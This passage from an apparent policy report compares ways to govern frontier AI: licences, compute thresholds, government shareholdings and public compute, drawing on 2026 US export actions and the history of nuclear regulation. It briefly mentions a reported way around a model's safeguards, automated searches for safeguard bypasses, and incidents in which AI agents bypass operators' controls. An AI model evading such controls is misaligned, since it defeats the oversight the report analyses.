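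Lawmakers can also base rules on what a model can do. In June 2026, an executive order told the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. This targets the danger more directly than a compute threshold does, but developers can't run the classified tests themselves. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the governance consultant De Mooy (2026) suggests publishing the abilities that trigger a review while keeping the test methods secret. Export officials did something similar for decades by publishing the key lengths at which encryption software required a licence.

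Lawmakers can base rules on the company as well as the model, as Anthropic's draft does with its spending test. Such a test would cover a lab that trained a very powerful model but sold nothing, which Senator Sanders's bill, S. 4825, would probably miss.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest law based on compute. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, and may argue that the presumption is wrong. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, fine developers, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

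In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. The table compares the European rules with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Test the model, reduce serious risks, secure the weights, report incidents | Can restrict or withdraw it from the EU market |
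| California, since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety plans, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | None |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large developers, on similar tests | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | None |

The penalties also differ widely. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. Suppose a lab with an annual turnover of $20 billion could save $20 million by skipping its safety tests. The EU could fine it up to $600 million, so even a one-in-thirty chance of paying the maximum would cancel the saving. A single Californian fine would cancel at most a twentieth of it.

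No federal law requires American developers to test their models. In September, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, but it relies on voluntary measures such as audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that three federal agencies published in October for handling incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls.

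The main federal rules on compute are export controls on chips. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule addressing a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Members of Congress also want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. Under one proposal, companies could never sell China their most advanced chips or let Chinese customers use such chips remotely.

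Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds that mandatory rules for frontier developers have support in both parties, but that their scope and timing are uncertain because a Republican president can veto them. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan has since been revising the FRONTIER Act, which she and Obernolte wrote together, so that it would override only weaker state laws. If S. 4825 does not pass before the current Congress ends, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

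### Two releases that officials held back

The executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review in which developers could give the government access to a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* rules out using the section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence. Officials had argued for weeks about how compulsory the review should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

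Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence on Anthropic anyway. Anthropic had recently released Fable 5, a public version of its more restricted Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. A letter on 12 June barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. The company couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for all customers.

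Officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow method, and that the method uncovered minor flaws other public models could also find. Outsiders couldn't judge who was right because the government didn't publish the letter or its reasons.

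The letter relied on export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export regulation lets it tell a company privately that it needs a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department fairly regularly sends such letters about chip exports to China.

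Applying that power to the use of an AI model was new. For years, the department had advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if it does not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority.

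The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rules on Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. On 30 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. De Mooy puts the length of the shutdown at nineteen days. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release.

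OpenAI's delay seems to have had no formal legal basis. On 26 June, the company released GPT-5.6 only to "a small group of trusted partners" (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026), saying the government had requested this. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared names with officials, who gave feedback. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners got access through Amazon's cloud. The restriction lasted about two weeks.

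OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said it shouldn't become the long-term default. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Lutnick warned Altman by phone against a public release without approval. Commerce had shut down a rival's models two weeks earlier, so Altman had good reason to take the warning seriously.

These cases weaken the claim that an owner can act faster than a regulator. The letter to Anthropic took effect within hours, and officials didn't have to find a breach of any safety rule. A government with half of Anthropic's votes would have had to act through the directors it elected. But those directors could have questioned the engineers about the bypass and perhaps chosen a milder measure than a ban on foreign users. They might not have known much more than the government, since Anthropic had worked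 with federal testers for weeks before the launch.

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the new practice a "backdoor licensing regime". De Mooy wants published thresholds, time limits and accountability. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finished its review framework by early August but kept it secret, and that nobody has to publish the results or say who took part. A government that acted through shares would face a similar complaint, because a shareholder doesn't have to publish criteria for its votes or offer an appeal.

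### The six decisions under each instrument

The table assumes that developers need a licence before release and that the compute threshold comes with European-style powers. The 5% stake, like the one Altman reportedly offered Washington, is too small to change any of the six decisions. The 50% stake lets its holder elect most of the board.

| Decision | Licence | Compute threshold | 5% stake | 50% stake with votes | Golden share | Public compute |
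|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | Yes | After release, in the EU | No | Yes | If listed | If the weights must stay |
| Pause a training run | Only if training needs a licence | Gives notice only | No | Yes, if directors know in time | If listed and reported | Yes |
| Protect weights | Yes, as a condition | Yes, as a duty | No | Yes, through budgets | Blocks transfers | Yes, up to a point |
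| Limit internal AI research | Hardly | Reports only | No | Yes, if directors can see it | Hard to define | On that machine |
| Choose which work to replace | Hardly | No | No | In part | Hardly | In part |
| Reach foreign and open-weight models | Sales at home | Sales in the EU | No | Own company's weights | Own company's weights | Models trained there |

A licence is the most reliable way to delay a release, because the company has to wait even if officials are busy. The Commission has no veto before release and has to act once it finds a problem. Directors with half the votes behind them can postpone a launch for any reason, and the holder of a golden share can do so if the share covers releases. The operator of a public data centre can hold back a model only if its weights are still stored there.

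Ownership is better suited than licensing or compute thresholds to pausing a training run. A licence required only for release comes too late, although Altman's 2023 proposal could have covered training as well. Under a compute threshold, officials learn that a large run is coming, but not whether something has gone wrong during it. A majority owner's directors could stop the run on a suspicion, provided someone told them about the problem. A government with a golden share can use its veto only if the company must report the event that triggers it, whereas a data-centre operator can end the job itself.

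Rules work quite well for protecting model weights. A licensing authority can require a security standard and send inspectors, and developers whose models cross the EU's compute threshold must secure both the model and the machines. With half of the votes, the government could pay for better security and replace managers who neglect it, while a golden share would only let it stop the company from handing the weights to somebody else. Public compute puts the weights behind the government's own security, but a machine that several labs share is a more attractive target for spies.

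Internal AI research is the hardest part of a lab's work for a regulator to control. A company that never releases a model may never need a licence for it. California makes large developers assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state, and the reworked FRONTIER Act would add audits where AI systems help to build new models, but neither limits internal use. The June letter to Anthropic went further, almost by accident, by stopping the company's foreign employees from using the models. A golden share would need a definition of "AI research" that separated it from ordinary programming, whereas directors could make that judgement case by case. A public data centre could refuse such work, but the lab could do it elsewhere.

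A licensing authority could set conditions on which work AI replaces, but neither Jayapal's outline nor Anthropic's draft lets it choose which jobs customers automate. Rules based on the number of operations in a training run don't address this question. A majority owner could direct engineers to build tools that help workers, while an owner with only a veto could just block particular products. The operator of a public data centre can favour projects that build such tools.

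A government can require foreign models to have a licence, or to meet European-style duties, before they are sold in its market. The EU can withdraw an American or Chinese model from its market without owning anything in either country, but it can't do much about copies that people have already downloaded. Chip export controls act earlier, since a lab without enough chips may not be able to train the model at all, but smuggling and rented computing power weaken them. Half of the votes in a company, or a suitable golden share, would only let a government stop that company from publishing weights, and public compute affects a foreign lab only if the lab rents it.

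### Cost, speed and reach

Anthropic's investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026. At that price, a 5% stake in this one company would cost about $48 billion, and a 50% stake about $480 billion.

| Instrument | Cost to the government | Speed once in place | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Staff and testing facilities | Weeks or months to approve, possibly hours to suspend | Everyone who operates or sells in the country |
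| Compute threshold | A smaller office | Duties apply at once, but stopping a model takes a separate decision | Everyone above the line who sells there |
| 5% stake | $48 billion | No control over decisions | One company |
| 50% stake with votes | $480 billion | Up to a year to elect directors, then days | One company |
| Golden share | Little money, but something to bargain with | A day | One company |
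| Public compute | About $53 billion to match the largest private site | Minutes | Its customers |

A stake is an asset the government could sell later. At 4% interest, borrowing $48 billion to buy it would cost about $1.9 billion a year, before counting dividends or changes in the share price. A licensing agency with 1,000 staff, at an average of $300,000 each including equipment, would cost $300 million a year and cover every developer in the country. Licensing delays would also impose costs on companies and their customers that don't appear in the government's budget.

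S. 4825 would take shares in many companies without paying for them. Shareholders would almost certainly sue, since the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. A licensing law would face lawsuits too, but it would not take anyone's shares.

### Combining the instruments

A compute threshold works well with licensing because it can determine who has to apply. Officials could then use tests to decide which models to refuse. They would need to adjust the threshold regularly and have a way to include dangerous models trained with little compute.

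Under S. 4825, a company that earns enough from a model is covered if training the model took at least 10²⁵ operations. For the owners of a company worth $100 billion, crossing that threshold would mean losing $50 billion in shares. They would have a strong incentive to stop at 9 × 10²⁴ operations and get the remaining performance from longer computation at run time. A safety reporting duty might cost the same company a few million dollars, so it would have much less reason to avoid it. A threshold that works for reporting rules may therefore be too easy to avoid when it determines who owns half of a company. The Treasury secretary could lower the threshold each year, but the bill's other categories, which cover companies that own large data centres or make AI chips, would be harder to avoid.

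A licence can also give the public some of the influence that usually comes with shares. Jayapal's outline would require each company to give board seats to a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. These directors would have inside information without the government buying shares. They would probably be a minority, so they could warn of danger but not stop a training run. A licensing authority could add a short list of vetoes to the charter, much like those attached to a golden share.

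A licensing authority could use public compute to test models. Training a frontier model takes far more chips than most governments own, but testing one takes many fewer. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time, measured in Nvidia's older A100 chips, on automated searches for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. Isambard-AI, the British public supercomputer, has 5,448 newer chips and could supply that much in less than a week. A machine of that size would let the authority check a frontier developer's test results on public computers, though it wouldn't give the government control over the developer's training.

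## What happened when the United States owned nuclear technology and then licensed it?

In 1946, Congress made the federal government the owner of every American nuclear reactor and of the material that fuels reactors and bombs. Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence in 1954 and to own the fuel in 1964.

### The government as sole owner

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most power reactors and to around 90% for bombs. Reactors can also turn uranium into plutonium, another bomb material. Enriched uranium and plutonium, known as fissile materials, were very scarce in the 1940s because they came from enormous plants the government had built during the war.

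The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). According to Buck's *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1983), the government would own all reactors and production plants, and the AEC would control technical information. Private corporations ran many of the plants as contractors. Congress did not have to buy out private owners because taxpayers had already paid for the plants.

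Government ownership let presidents decide how much nuclear material to produce without persuading a company. In January 1964, President Johnson cut production of enriched uranium by a quarter and shut four plutonium reactors, hoping that other countries would do the same. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later announced cuts too, though the Americans had difficulty verifying them. A licensing authority can refuse to license an unsafe plant, but it would need a specific legal power to make a whole industry produce less.

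The government had much less control over knowledge. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, with help from spies who had worked on the American wartime project.

Public ownership didn't guarantee safety. In December 1949, the government's plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, deliberately released thousands of curies (a unit of radioactivity) of radioactive iodine in a secret military experiment. The public found out in 1986. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a privately owned and licensed reactor in Pennsylvania, released less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses American reactors. One experiment and one accident aren't enough to show which kind of owner is safer, but in 1949 nobody outside the government was in a position to object.

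### Why Congress let companies in

In the early 1950s, few people thought the United States would need nuclear electricity soon. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000) traces the 1954 Act mostly to fear that Britain or the Soviet Union would take the lead, and to a wish to show that the technology behind the hydrogen bomb could also do good. Companies told Congress they couldn't make progress without access to secret data.

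The 1954 Act opened much of that data to companies and let them own reactors under licence. The government kept title to the fuel and lent it out. The AEC waived the usual charge for seven years for companies that joined its demonstration programme, so it used its ownership of the fuel partly to subsidise them.

By 1964, the government had less reason to own the fuel. Johnson's cut in production suggests that fuel was no longer scarce, and nuclear power had begun to look profitable. In December 1963, a New Jersey utility had ordered a reactor for Oyster Creek because it expected the plant to compete with coal without government help. But the manufacturer, General Electric, had offered a fixed price of $66 million and expected to lose money on it. In August 1964, the Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act let companies own fissile material and required private ownership of power-reactor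 fuel from mid-1973.

| | After the 1946 Act | After the 1954 Act | After the 1964 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Government only | Companies, with a licence | Companies, with a licence |
| Reactor fuel | Government | Government, which lent it to companies | Companies, after a transition |
| Enrichment plants | Government | Government | Government, which sold enrichment as a service |
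| Technical data | Under AEC control | Largely open to industry | Largely open to industry |

After 1954, utilities chose whether to build a reactor, where to put it and which design to use. The AEC could refuse a plan or demand changes, but it couldn't make a utility build a reactor. Once the 1964 Act took full effect, the AEC also lost the right to take back fuel as its owner. It still had some influence over utilities through the enrichment plants, because reactors need fresh fuel every year or two.

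### What the licence required

A company first needed a construction permit, which the AEC granted if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at the proposed site without undue risk to the public. After building the plant, the company needed a second approval to load fuel, for which it had to meet all the safety requirements. AEC staff reviewed each application, then a panel of outside experts called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed it, and the commissioners decided. Other rules covered operators' qualifications, radiation doses and the safeguarding of fissile material.

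Engineers had too little experience with reactors for the AEC to write general standards, so it judged each application separately. In 1956, the chairman of the advisory committee told Congress that deciding whether a hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment". The AEC could therefore stop a reactor it doubted was safe without proving it was dangerous, much as an owner could.

Licensing brought in private investment, but the public still carried much of the risk because private owners didn't want to bear the full cost of an accident. Insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, and a General Electric executive told Congress that the company would stop work on a plant in Illinois unless the government added more. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million in government cover. An accident that did $1 billion of harm would still have left victims $440 million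 short unless Congress voted more money.

### A breeder reactor near Detroit

The 1954 Act gave the AEC two jobs, encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety, according to the NRC's *History*. The AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements heavy enough to hold back the industry. The commissioners wanted private companies to build the reactors, but some members of Congress were impatient. A 1956 bill that would have ordered the AEC to build six pilot reactors itself narrowly failed. Congress might try again if companies held back, so the commissioners had a strong reason to keep them interested.

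That January, a group of utilities had applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fissile material than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee reported that there wasn't enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to give the committee's report to the governor of Michigan.

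In August 1956, the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before operating the reactor. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they wouldn't ordinarily issue a permit on those terms, but said waiting "might delay a very important program". Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, but the accident caused no dangerous release outside the plant.

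When the commissioners voted, the government still owned the fuel the reactor would need. It could have stopped the project by denying a licence or by refusing to lend the fuel. But the same commission made both decisions and wanted the reactor built, so the power to withhold fuel added little protection.

Congress responded by giving the advisory committee a basis in law, making its reports on licence applications public and requiring a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three changes, but accepted them because they came in the same bill as the accident insurance.

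### Too many applications

Utilities ordered 4 reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%. Each employee therefore had nearly five times as many cases. The average construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than 18 months by 1970, and utilities complained bitterly about the delays.

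The new reactors were also much larger than any engineers had run. Before Oyster Creek began operating in 1969, the AEC had issued permits for 38 larger reactors. A government that built all the reactors itself could have waited to see how the first large one performed. Under licensing, applicants set the pace, and the AEC would have had to turn down dozens of them to slow it.

### Test results that the AEC withheld

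A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it can melt if the cooling water escapes. In 1967, an AEC task force concluded that the containment building around a large reactor might not hold if the fuel melted. Emergency cooling therefore became the main protection against a disaster.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then pumped in emergency water, but about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the same break without reaching the core. The AEC hadn't expected this result, though it didn't prove that the emergency systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

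The AEC withheld the results from the congressional committee that oversaw it while its staff hurried to write temporary rules. It was under pressure to license reactors faster, and its chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder programme. The AEC had already moved money to that programme from safety research on existing reactor designs. When the news came out, critics called for a halt to licensing. Public hearings on the rules took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcripts.

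Schmidt's argument that ownership brings inside knowledge holds here, because the AEC owned the test site and learned of the problem first. But its commissioners had reasons to keep what they knew to themselves.

### The split of 1974

After the breeder dispute, congressional staff considered splitting the AEC into separate agencies for promotion and regulation. They advised against it, mainly because they thought a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. The AEC gave its regulatory staff their own director in 1961 and moved them to a different building in 1963, but the same commissioners still had the final say over both promotion and regulation.

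By the early 1970s, one critic had compared the arrangement to "letting the fox guard the henhouse". In 1971, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC's environmental reviews of new reactors made "a mockery" of the law that required them. The licensing system had made this outside control possible, because opponents could challenge how the AEC handled a particular plant.

President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research, development and weapons production. Of the roughly 8,300 employees Buck counts, fewer than a quarter went to the NRC.

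Accounts differ on the reasons for the split. The NRC (2014) emphasises that the split separated the regulator from the promoter, which it says led the way to credible oversight. Buck thinks the more important reason was that, during an energy crisis, the government no longer wanted an agency devoted to one technology. Nixon had also wanted a new agency that could license reactors faster. These motives are compatible, but they suggest that concern about safety might not have been enough on its own to cause the split.

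After the split, officials who promoted nuclear power could no longer overrule safety decisions. The split didn't prevent the Three Mile Island accident four years later, after which the NRC tightened its rules on operator training and put at least two inspectors at every plant. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of attempts to reform the NRC. The latest are the 2024 ADVANCE Act and an executive order by President Trump.

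### Are chips like uranium?

The nuclear case supports using ownership when the government is the only builder and the key material is scarce. The government turned to licensing when it wanted companies to invest, and accepted that they would decide what to build. The two approaches are hard to compare because the government mainly owned weapons plants and mainly licensed power stations. The Atomic Energy Commission's record shows that the choice between ownership and licensing matters less when the officials in charge want the project to go ahead whatever the risk.

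Sastry and colleagues, who support rules based on computing power, compare training an AI model with enriching uranium. Both are slow and expensive and need special equipment. An AI chip is like a centrifuge, and a data centre is like an enrichment plant. Governments could track chips much as inspectors track nuclear material.

Inspectors also estimate a country's "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could enrich enough uranium for one bomb. They could similarly estimate how quickly a data centre could complete a run of a given size. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 58 days on 20,000 chips, or about 12 days on 100,000.

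Chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment in that their production depends on fewer companies. Sastry and colleagues note that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each type of equipment that the main group of nuclear exporters controls, while some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. But chips aren't radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders can't find them.

The nuclear analogy is weakest once a model exists. Someone with a bomb design still needs fissile material, which is hard to make, while someone with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. A government that controlled all the large data centres could decide who trained a model, but would lose much of that control if the weights leaked. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments should act before dangerous weights become widely available, whereas nuclear controls developed over decades,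 often in response to crises.

Chips also have far more everyday uses than enriched uranium, which goes mainly into reactors and weapons. The same chips can translate documents, search for new drugs or train a dangerous model. A government that owned them all would have to decide which hospitals, businesses and universities could use them, or hire private companies to decide. An agency that owned only the largest data centres would have fewer customers to assess, but labs could use smaller data centres instead.

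The biggest difference between nuclear technology and AI is who paid for the equipment. From 1950, the AEC spent $3 billion over three years on new production plants, about 0.8% of one year's American output at the time. The same share today would be roughly $250 billion, or a third of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. A government that took over data centres would normally have to buy out their owners. The American nuclear industry moved from public to private hands, so its history offers little guidance on how a government could take a private industry into public ownership.

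The Energy Department now offers three of the AEC's old sites, Paducah, Portsmouth and Savannah River, for private data centres. The plants there were part of the AEC's expansion in the early 1950s. The government owned the machines in those plants and decided what they made, but at the data centres it would own only the land.

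## Does a government with a financial stake regulate less strictly?

The Atomic Energy Commission was lenient with reactors because it wanted a nuclear industry. A government that owned shares in AI companies would have a financial reason to be lenient too, since any rule that reduced the companies' profits would also reduce the value of its shares.

### The case against owning what you regulate

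Sanders and Schneier, who would rather tax AI companies and build a public model, argue that a government with shares would want to remove regulations, suppress competition and encourage the use of AI even where it does harm. If Nvidia's value rose from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the public's holding would double, so they expect the fund's managers to support chip sales at home and abroad as eagerly as private investors do. The American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* adds that companies could use the government's seat on the board to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors, and that some businesses would choose an AI supplier for its connections to the White House.

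The US government already has a financial interest in AI companies through tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, it gets 21 cents of each extra dollar of taxable profit. A 5% stake would give it a claim on about 4 cents more, while the 50% stake proposed in S. 4825 would bring the total to about 60 cents. A stake matters more while companies pay less than the full rate, for example because they are deducting the cost of new data centres. Sanders and Schneier favour a tax on data centres' energy use, which would also bring in more money as the industry grew.

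The lab in the earlier examples could save $20 million by skipping safety tests, which would cost outsiders $50 million. The government would then gain $4.2 million in tax if it had no shares, about $5 million if it owned 5% of the lab and about $12 million if it owned half. A government that counted all the harm would insist on the tests in every case. A government with no shares would prefer the lab to skip them only if it counted less than about 8 cents of each dollar of harm, but with half the shares it would prefer this if it counted less than 24 cents.

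The objection therefore assumes that officials pay much more attention to the money than to the harm. That is plausible because a share price changes every day, while the harm from a missing test may come years later or never.

Voters might also resist strict rules that could reduce their payments from the fund. The sponsors' U.S. Senate summary of S. 4825 estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion of shares and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. If a new safety law reduced the fund's value by a tenth, the payment would fall by about $100 a person. The bill sets the annual amount at 5% of the fund's average value over the same fiscal year, so a fall in share prices would quickly reduce payments.

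The fund would also need $350 billion in cash a year, which is 5 percent of $7 trillion, and the U.S. Senate bill doesn't require it to sell shares to raise the money. If the money came only from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total, because the fund would own half of each. That is nearly as much as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. The fund's directors would be under pressure to favour whatever produced cash soonest.

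The last part of the objection is that a government will rescue a failing company it partly owns. The Congressional Research Service reports that a group of large technology companies with AI businesses makes up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, and that earlier investment booms, such as in canals and railways, often ended in sharp falls. It warns that concentrated investment by governments and others could draw capital away from the rest of the economy, and that society might bear some of the cost of a bust. A government that owned half of these companies would lose money directly in a crash, which would give it another reason to step in.

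### Why would a company offer the shares?

Sanders and Schneier think the owners of AI companies are open to public stakes because they expect to gain more from policies that protect the government's investment than they give up. Kalash calls a small stake "political insurance" because giving up some equity may cost a company less than punitive regulation, an antitrust case or a forced break-up.

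Suppose a company worth $1 trillion fears a break-up that would cost its shareholders $300 billion. Giving the government 5% of the company costs them $50 billion, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the break-up by at least about 17 percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from a passive stake, so a company that makes the offer may believe its regulators are easy to influence. It may also have other reasons, such as winning public trust, which Kalash thinks AI companies lack and could earn some of by sharing their gains.

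### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

The closest evidence on how governments regulate their own facilities comes from American environmental law. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities that do the same work under the same rules. It covers about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and about 4,300 large water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. It controls for differences between states and years, past violations, and the income and ethnic make-up of the surrounding county.

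| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean-air rules during the year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent clean-air violations | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water that breaks health rules | 14% more violations | Yes |
| Failing to test water or report results properly | 29% more violations | Yes |
| Any sanction for a clean-air violation, including a warning | 1% less likely | No |
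| A fine for a clean-air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

One explanation for the difference is that public utilities have a harder time complying and are harder to punish. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, whereas the manager of a public one has to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes. Fining a city's water utility takes money from the people the regulator is trying to protect, and closing it isn't realistic. Public bodies also have allies in government who can get a penalty overturned.

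When the study included every large source of air pollution instead of only power plants and hospitals, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically significant. Public facilities may also have harder jobs, since a city can't stop supplying a district with old pipes. The federal Environmental Protection Agency and the states regulated the facilities but mostly had no financial stake in them. Local governments owned about 95% of the public water utilities. The study therefore shows that regulators are gentler in some ways with public bodies, but not that profit is the reason.

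The biggest gap was in testing and reporting, which managers control more than they control river quality. Most duties in American AI laws also involve assessing models and reporting problems. A publicly owned AI lab might therefore do worse on the duties that outsiders depend on for information.

### Nuclear reactors after a sale

Starting in the late 1990s, price-regulated American utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at the ones the utilities kept, and found that safety improved after the transfers. Hausman reports fewer fires, serious enforcement actions and unplanned changes in power, and less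 radiation exposure for workers. These estimates are imprecise because accidents are rare.

Hausman's explanation is that a reactor earns a great deal each day it runs, so its owner wants to avoid any problem that might lead the regulator to shut it down. The utilities had less to lose because regulated prices covered their costs. She stresses that this incentive works only if a strict regulator can close unsafe plants.

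*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrects what it describes as problems with the data and methods in this research, and finds a much smaller effect on unplanned reactor shutdowns. The effect is statistically insignificant when 2008 and 2009 are left out. These results weaken the claim that safety improved, but they don't show that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

The reactor sales mostly compare two kinds of private owner, because the sellers were investor-owned utilities, according to *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019). They are therefore weak evidence for private over public ownership, though people sometimes cite them that way. Hausman's result is more useful as evidence about shutdowns. If a regulator can suspend a profitable AI model, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's in June 2026, the model's owner has a financial reason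 to be careful. A government that owned half of the company would lose money from the same suspension, so companies might doubt that it would order one.

### State-owned companies and the environment

Hsu, Liang and Matos (2017), in *Leviathan Inc. and corporate environmental engagement*, reached a more favourable conclusion about state ownership. They found that listed companies with state owners did more about environmental issues than other listed companies, and improved more after the 2009 Copenhagen Accord on climate change. The effect came from shares that domestic governments held directly, not from those held by sovereign wealth funds or foreign governments.

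The published version of *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement* covers 44 countries from 2004 to 2017. It finds that state-owned companies did more on environmental issues, especially in countries with weak environmental regulation and insecure energy supplies. They also did more on social issues, but were no better governed.

Three differences probably explain most of the disagreement with Konisky and Teodoro. Hsu and colleagues measured engagement, which a company can show by adopting policies and targets, whereas Konisky and Teodoro counted broken rules. Listed companies also have private shareholders and publish detailed accounts, unlike a city water department. Finally, American environmental law was already strict, so a public owner had less to add. In a country with weak rules, a public owner can demand more than the law requires.

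The United States has no federal law requiring developers to test their models, so on AI it looks more like the countries where Hsu and colleagues found the strongest effect. Public directors might therefore achieve something now. But if Congress passed a strict law, the main risk would be that officials enforced it leniently against companies the government owned.

Research on China suggests that the kind of state owner matters too. *Government's green grip* finds that companies under the most central and the most local levels of government had worse environmental performance than those under levels in between. Several authorities can put pressure on a company, but local governments also have the freedom to protect their own companies. Liang and Langbein find that provinces where state companies were more dominant emitted less sulphur dioxide, but the effect was significant only where there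 were few corruption investigations.

### Norway's two kinds of oil holding

Sanders and Schneier cite Norway as a warning. They write that the country's sovereign wealth fund has not steered oil companies towards greener policies, and that the government's dependence on these companies has held back climate action. They give no data for either claim, and only the second is about the effect on government policy.

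Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests only abroad, so it owns no shares in Equinor, the country's main oil company. It holds small stakes in foreign companies such as Exxon Mobil and Shell, which operate mostly outside Norwegian law. These stakes are too small to let it direct a company, but it does vote as a shareholder, including on AI. In 2023 it supported shareholder proposals for emissions targets at Exxon and Chevron, and both failed. The fund's record therefore shows how little influence small stakes give, but it is weak evidence on whether governments regulate companies less strictly when they own shares in them.

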